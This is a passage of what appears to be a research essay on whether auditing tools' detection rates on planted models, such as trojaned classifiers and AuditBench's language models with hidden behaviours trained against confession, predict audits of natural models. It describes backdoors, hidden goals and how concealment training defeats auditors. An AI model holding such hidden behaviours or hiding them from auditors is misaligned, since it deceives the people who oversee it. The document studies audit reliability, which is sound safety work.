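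In the language model, the four-way check would still show which words interact, how strongly and in which direction, provided the fine-tuning worked. The answer key would not include the components that combine the words, so it could be used to score a tool that reports pairs of input words but not one that reports a circuit. If a tool did well on the first two models and badly on the third, the cause could be the size of the model, the natural text around the words or the way fine-tuning stores a rule. Training a small transformer on natural text with the same planted pairs would help separate these explanations.

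## What a detection rate on planted models says about an audit

Suppose a tool finds 80% of the interactions planted in a testbed. An auditor then runs it on a new language model and finds nothing. To take this as reassurance, the auditor has to accept four premises:

1. The tool finds planted interactions at a known rate.
2. The planting worked, so the testbed models really contain what the answer key lists.
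3. Natural interactions resemble planted ones closely enough for the rate to carry over.
4. The auditor can search without knowing what to look for.

If all four hold, finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there.

An auditor wants to rule out interactions behind unwanted behaviour, such as bad advice that appears only when two conditions hold together. A tool that reported no interactions at all in a real language model would almost certainly be wrong, because adding pair terms improved Ma, Mei and Sala's predictions for every model and behaviour they tried. A false alarm in an audit is therefore often a real but harmless interaction that the auditor mistakes for a harmful one.

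### What the published rates measure

No published test seems to give a detection rate for interactions planted in a language model. The crosscoder experiment with a hidden trigger had no threshold, so it has no rate either. In the tests closest to auditing, researchers plant a behaviour and check whether people or agents can find it.

In an early test on planted models, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) put 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears. The triggers were small patches, visual styles such as a jellybean texture, and everyday objects such as a fork. Nine tools generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger, and 100 people per tool tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. People chose correctly 47% of the time with the best tool and 49%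 with the output of all nine, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The paper also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger, and most barely beat a simple edge detector, if at all.

Four of the trojans are conjunctions. A green star patch, for example, makes the network answer "orangutan" only if the picture shows a wallet. For each relabelled wallet picture, the training data also had a picture of something else that had the star but kept its correct label, so the network had to learn both conditions. Averaged over the nine tools, 24% of people chose the right patch when it worked on only one class of picture, compared with 43% when it worked on any picture. There were only two patches of each kind, so the difference may just reflect which patches were used. People also only had to identify the trigger, not the class of picture it worked on, and the tools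 that started from existing pictures were given pictures of the right class.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test built from language models. It has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour is in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for 56 models in total. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair was then trained on answers without confessions, and the other was trained with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

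The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
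| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of the model's answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. All of these are black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. Honesty steering is a white-box tool, because it changes the model's activations.

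The best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in 58% of runs on average, but its success rate varied widely between types of model. Among models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those given the weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those given KTO. Each of the four combinations of training data and training against confession has 14 models, so the rate on models trained on conversations must average about 31%.

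The success of white-box tools also depended on the training method. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models without KTO. On KTO models, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. For the hardest type, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

The detection rate also depends on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Each tool had 896 runs, so its average detection rate has little sampling error for the 14 behaviours tested, but is much weaker evidence about behaviours outside that set.

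None of these figures is a detection rate for interactions. Sheshadri and colleagues know what their models do, but fine-tuning determined how the networks do it. For example, the behaviour that favours Anthropic researchers looks like a conjunction of who is asking and whether they want feedback. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but with scaffolded user sampling the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When the models wrote user messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. This revealed the condition, but not where or how the network combines it with the request for feedback.

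### Whether the planting worked

If planting fails, a tool that correctly finds nothing is scored as having missed something. Planting can also add a behavior that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts from their first set of models and found that, in 20% of them, the model had continued its answer by inventing a reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO, and about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

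Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, before using them. Their preregistered criteria required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in its rate over the original Qwen3-14B also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed included those meant to show flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia.

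This doesn't show that six of the models lack their behaviours. A subtle bias might appear in fewer than half of the answers by design, and a flattery model may be hard to tell apart from an ordinary chatbot. The main AuditBench results also come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more than the untrained model did. But missing behaviours could greatly lower a detection rate. If only 7 of 13 models had their behaviour, a tool that found 80% of those and got no credit on the others would score 43%.

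A high rate of the behaviour is not enough to show that a model has the planted interaction. A model meant to act only when A and B are both present would pass a test on prompts with both even if A alone triggered the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend also testing matched prompts without the trigger. With two conditions, that means testing all four combinations, the same four used to calculate the second difference.

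### Whether natural cases resemble planted ones

This premise has the strongest evidence against it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow topic or task, with the originals. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Decoding this average into words, or adding it to the model's activations while it generated text, often revealed the training topic. An agent given these results and five exchanges with the models identified the general topic or aim for 91% of them. The best agent without these results identified 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

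Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. So a tool can do well on narrowly trained models by detecting a trace that a natural behaviour would not leave.

The testbed design with matched pairs of words would partly protect against this. Fine-tuning a language model on the testbed might leave a trace of the chosen words, but the additive pairs should leave about the same trace as the interacting ones. A tool that relied on that trace could list the words without identifying which of them interact.

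A follow-up shows how much the training method can matter even when models behave alike. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For the "integrated" versions, they modified part of the original model's training data instead of adding a separate training stage at the end. They also trained "students" on the outputs of the first set of models. The table shows how often an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the quirk.

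| How the model acquired the quirk | Success with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods, average | 41.1% |
| Integrated into the original training | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on preferences between answers | 5.6% |

Integrated training is probably the closest of these methods to how a behaviour would arise naturally, and it cut the success rate to about a quarter of the average. These results cover only three quirks, in models with only about a billion parameters. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks, tools and base models, so we can't derive a general correction factor. Mixing in unrelated data is the usual remedy, but it made the quirk harder to find in only two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about equally hard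 in four.

Natural behaviours provide a more direct test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected surprising responses from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters, originally "max" and "min", reduced this to 1 of 30. Agents then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions.

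According to Karvonen and colleagues, a quirk from narrow fine-tuning often shows up as a concept that has no reason to be active, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something ordinary in the prompt. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues checked for causal statements in the outputs of one tool, which describes activations in plain language, and found that these outputs linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

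This suggests that the tools may miss interactions too, since these are also relations between things that a tool may name separately. However, the result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering, the tools best suited to measuring a second difference, because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. The agent also knew which behaviour it had to explain, so the test doesn't show how often the tools would find an unknown one.

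### Searching without a target

Most tests give the auditor help that a real audit wouldn't. The AuditBench agent is told that there is a planted behaviour, and it always ends with ten guesses, so it can't conclude that a model is clean. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), two automated auditors were told to look for a preference of some kind, but not its topic. Casper and colleagues' tools were given the wrong answer that the trigger produced.

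Human auditors have sometimes succeeded with less information. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. In another game, however, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Kane and colleagues' own method avoids the need for one kind of prior knowledge but requires examples of the unwanted behaviour. They fine-tune a small part of a model on a few hundred such examples and compare how well it and other models learn the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context tends to learn it more readily. This distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the check from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the examples only resembled the planted behaviours. The method also worked on a natural behaviour, pretending to have run code. With 5% of the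 trainable parameters, a Qwen model reached 64% of its full fine-tuning score for that behaviour, compared with 0% for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs.

The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but needs to think of the behaviour and provide examples of it. The method doesn't reveal the trigger, so it can't show which conditions interact. Kane and colleagues did not establish its rates of misses and false alarms.

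An auditor can search through pairs of features without first guessing the behaviour, but there are many pairs to check. A dictionary the size of PolySAE's has 134 million, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce around 134,000 false reports. The auditor would have to narrow the reports down by what the pairs do, which again requires some idea of which behaviour is unwanted.

Even directly asking a model about hidden goals can produce false alarms. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked a Llama model with no planted behaviour about hidden goals. Under the most direct instructions, 9% of its answers counted as confessions that it wanted users to become emotionally attached to it, and 6.5% as confessions of self-promotion. The model seems to invent a plausible goal when pressed for one. If the answers were independent,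 an auditor who collected 50 of them would have a 99% chance of getting at least one false confession about emotional attachment.

AuditBench can't show how often its agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a clean model, because every model in the main test has one. This limits what we can learn about an audit from its success rates. A tool that made the agent more likely to report a planted behaviour in any model might raise its success rate without making it any better at telling clean models from planted ones.

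### What finding nothing is worth

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has an unwanted interaction. Let d be the tool's detection rate for such interactions and α its false-alarm rate on models without one. After a negative result, the probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − α)].

Suppose 5% of models have the interaction (p = 5%) and the tool wrongly flags 10% of those that don't (α = 10%). Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the interaction and 950 don't. With a detection rate of 80%, the tool misses 10 of the 50 and correctly clears 855 of the 950. So 10 of the 865 cleared models have the interaction, or about 1.2%. If the detection rate is 80% on planted interactions but only 30% on natural ones, the tool misses 35, and about 3.9% of the cleared models have the interaction.

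| Detection rate on natural cases | Probability after finding nothing | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 58% | 2.4% | 23% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the tool reports an interaction equally often whether or not one is present, so its result doesn't change the probability that there is one. The starting probability also matters. If it were 50% instead of 5%, a negative result from the tool with the 80% detection rate would still leave an 18% probability of an interaction.

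The rate in the formula has to be the detection rate for natural cases, which nobody knows. An auditor who thinks 80% and 30% are equally likely should use the average, 55%, which gives 2.6%. Testing more planted models of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help show which rate applies to natural cases. The example's drop from 80% to 30% is proportionally smaller than the drop Szablewski and colleagues saw with integrated training.

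Repeating the same audit is less useful than it seems. If misses were independent, six negative results from the 30% tool would lower the probability about as much as one from the 80% tool. But a clean model would pass all six runs only 53% of the time, because each run has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Misses are also unlikely to be independent. On one AuditBench model that argues against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Running the chat audit again would mostly repeat the same failure, so a different kind of tool is usually better.

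Some cases may be out of reach for every tool. In theory, there can be planted behaviours that no efficient test can find.

### What a failure on planted models is worth

Planted tests are easier to defend as a minimum that a tool has to meet before anyone relies on it for harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar case for their test, where anyone could get the answer by running the edited prompt. Interpretability tools matter most for questions that can't be checked this way, and a tool's failure on a question that can be checked is a bad sign for how it will do on the others.

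If a tool finds 30% of planted interactions, and natural ones are at least as hard to find, then under the assumptions above a negative audit result can't lower the probability below 3.9%.

The argument fails if planting the interactions made them harder to find, as with the small gradients in InterpBench models. Damage from fine-tuning could also make them harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of Pando's decision-tree models, which answer questions such as whether to buy a car with given attributes. Trees with more than one level usually contain interactions between the attributes. The released models had been trained to give one-word answers. Compared with the original model, they scored 86% for the quality of their chat responses and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked.

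Wang and colleagues retrained each model to follow the same rule using preferences between answers, which repaired much of the damage, and then checked nine tools. For the logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations into words, rules tended to become easier to find in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models based on Szablewski and colleagues' quirks, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. These correlations could arise because the training method affects both the damage and the readability of the rule, but they make it plausible that some tools fail on a planted model because training damaged it.

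The agent can also cause a failure. In AuditBench, the agent never used the unscaffolded text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With that tool, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. A researcher who had tested only the unscaffolded version would have concluded that text completion was useless. Newer agents may need less scaffolding, so low scores from this test can become outdated quickly.

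Narrow training can therefore leave a trace that makes a model easier to audit, but it can also do damage that makes the model harder to audit. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool. Casper and colleagues expected the trojans in their own benchmark to be easier to find than real bugs, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, but they thought it unclear how much a failure on the benchmark should count against a tool.

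A failure is more convincing evidence against a tool if it persists after the likely artefacts of planting are removed. One can test gradient-based tools on models that are less certain of their answers. To repair damage from fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues suggest blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which restores general abilities while keeping as much of the planted behaviour as possible. One must then measure the second difference again, because blending may also have weakened the interaction. If the interaction is still at full strength, the model otherwise works normally, and the tool still misses the interaction under several training methods, the planting no longer plausibly explains the failure.
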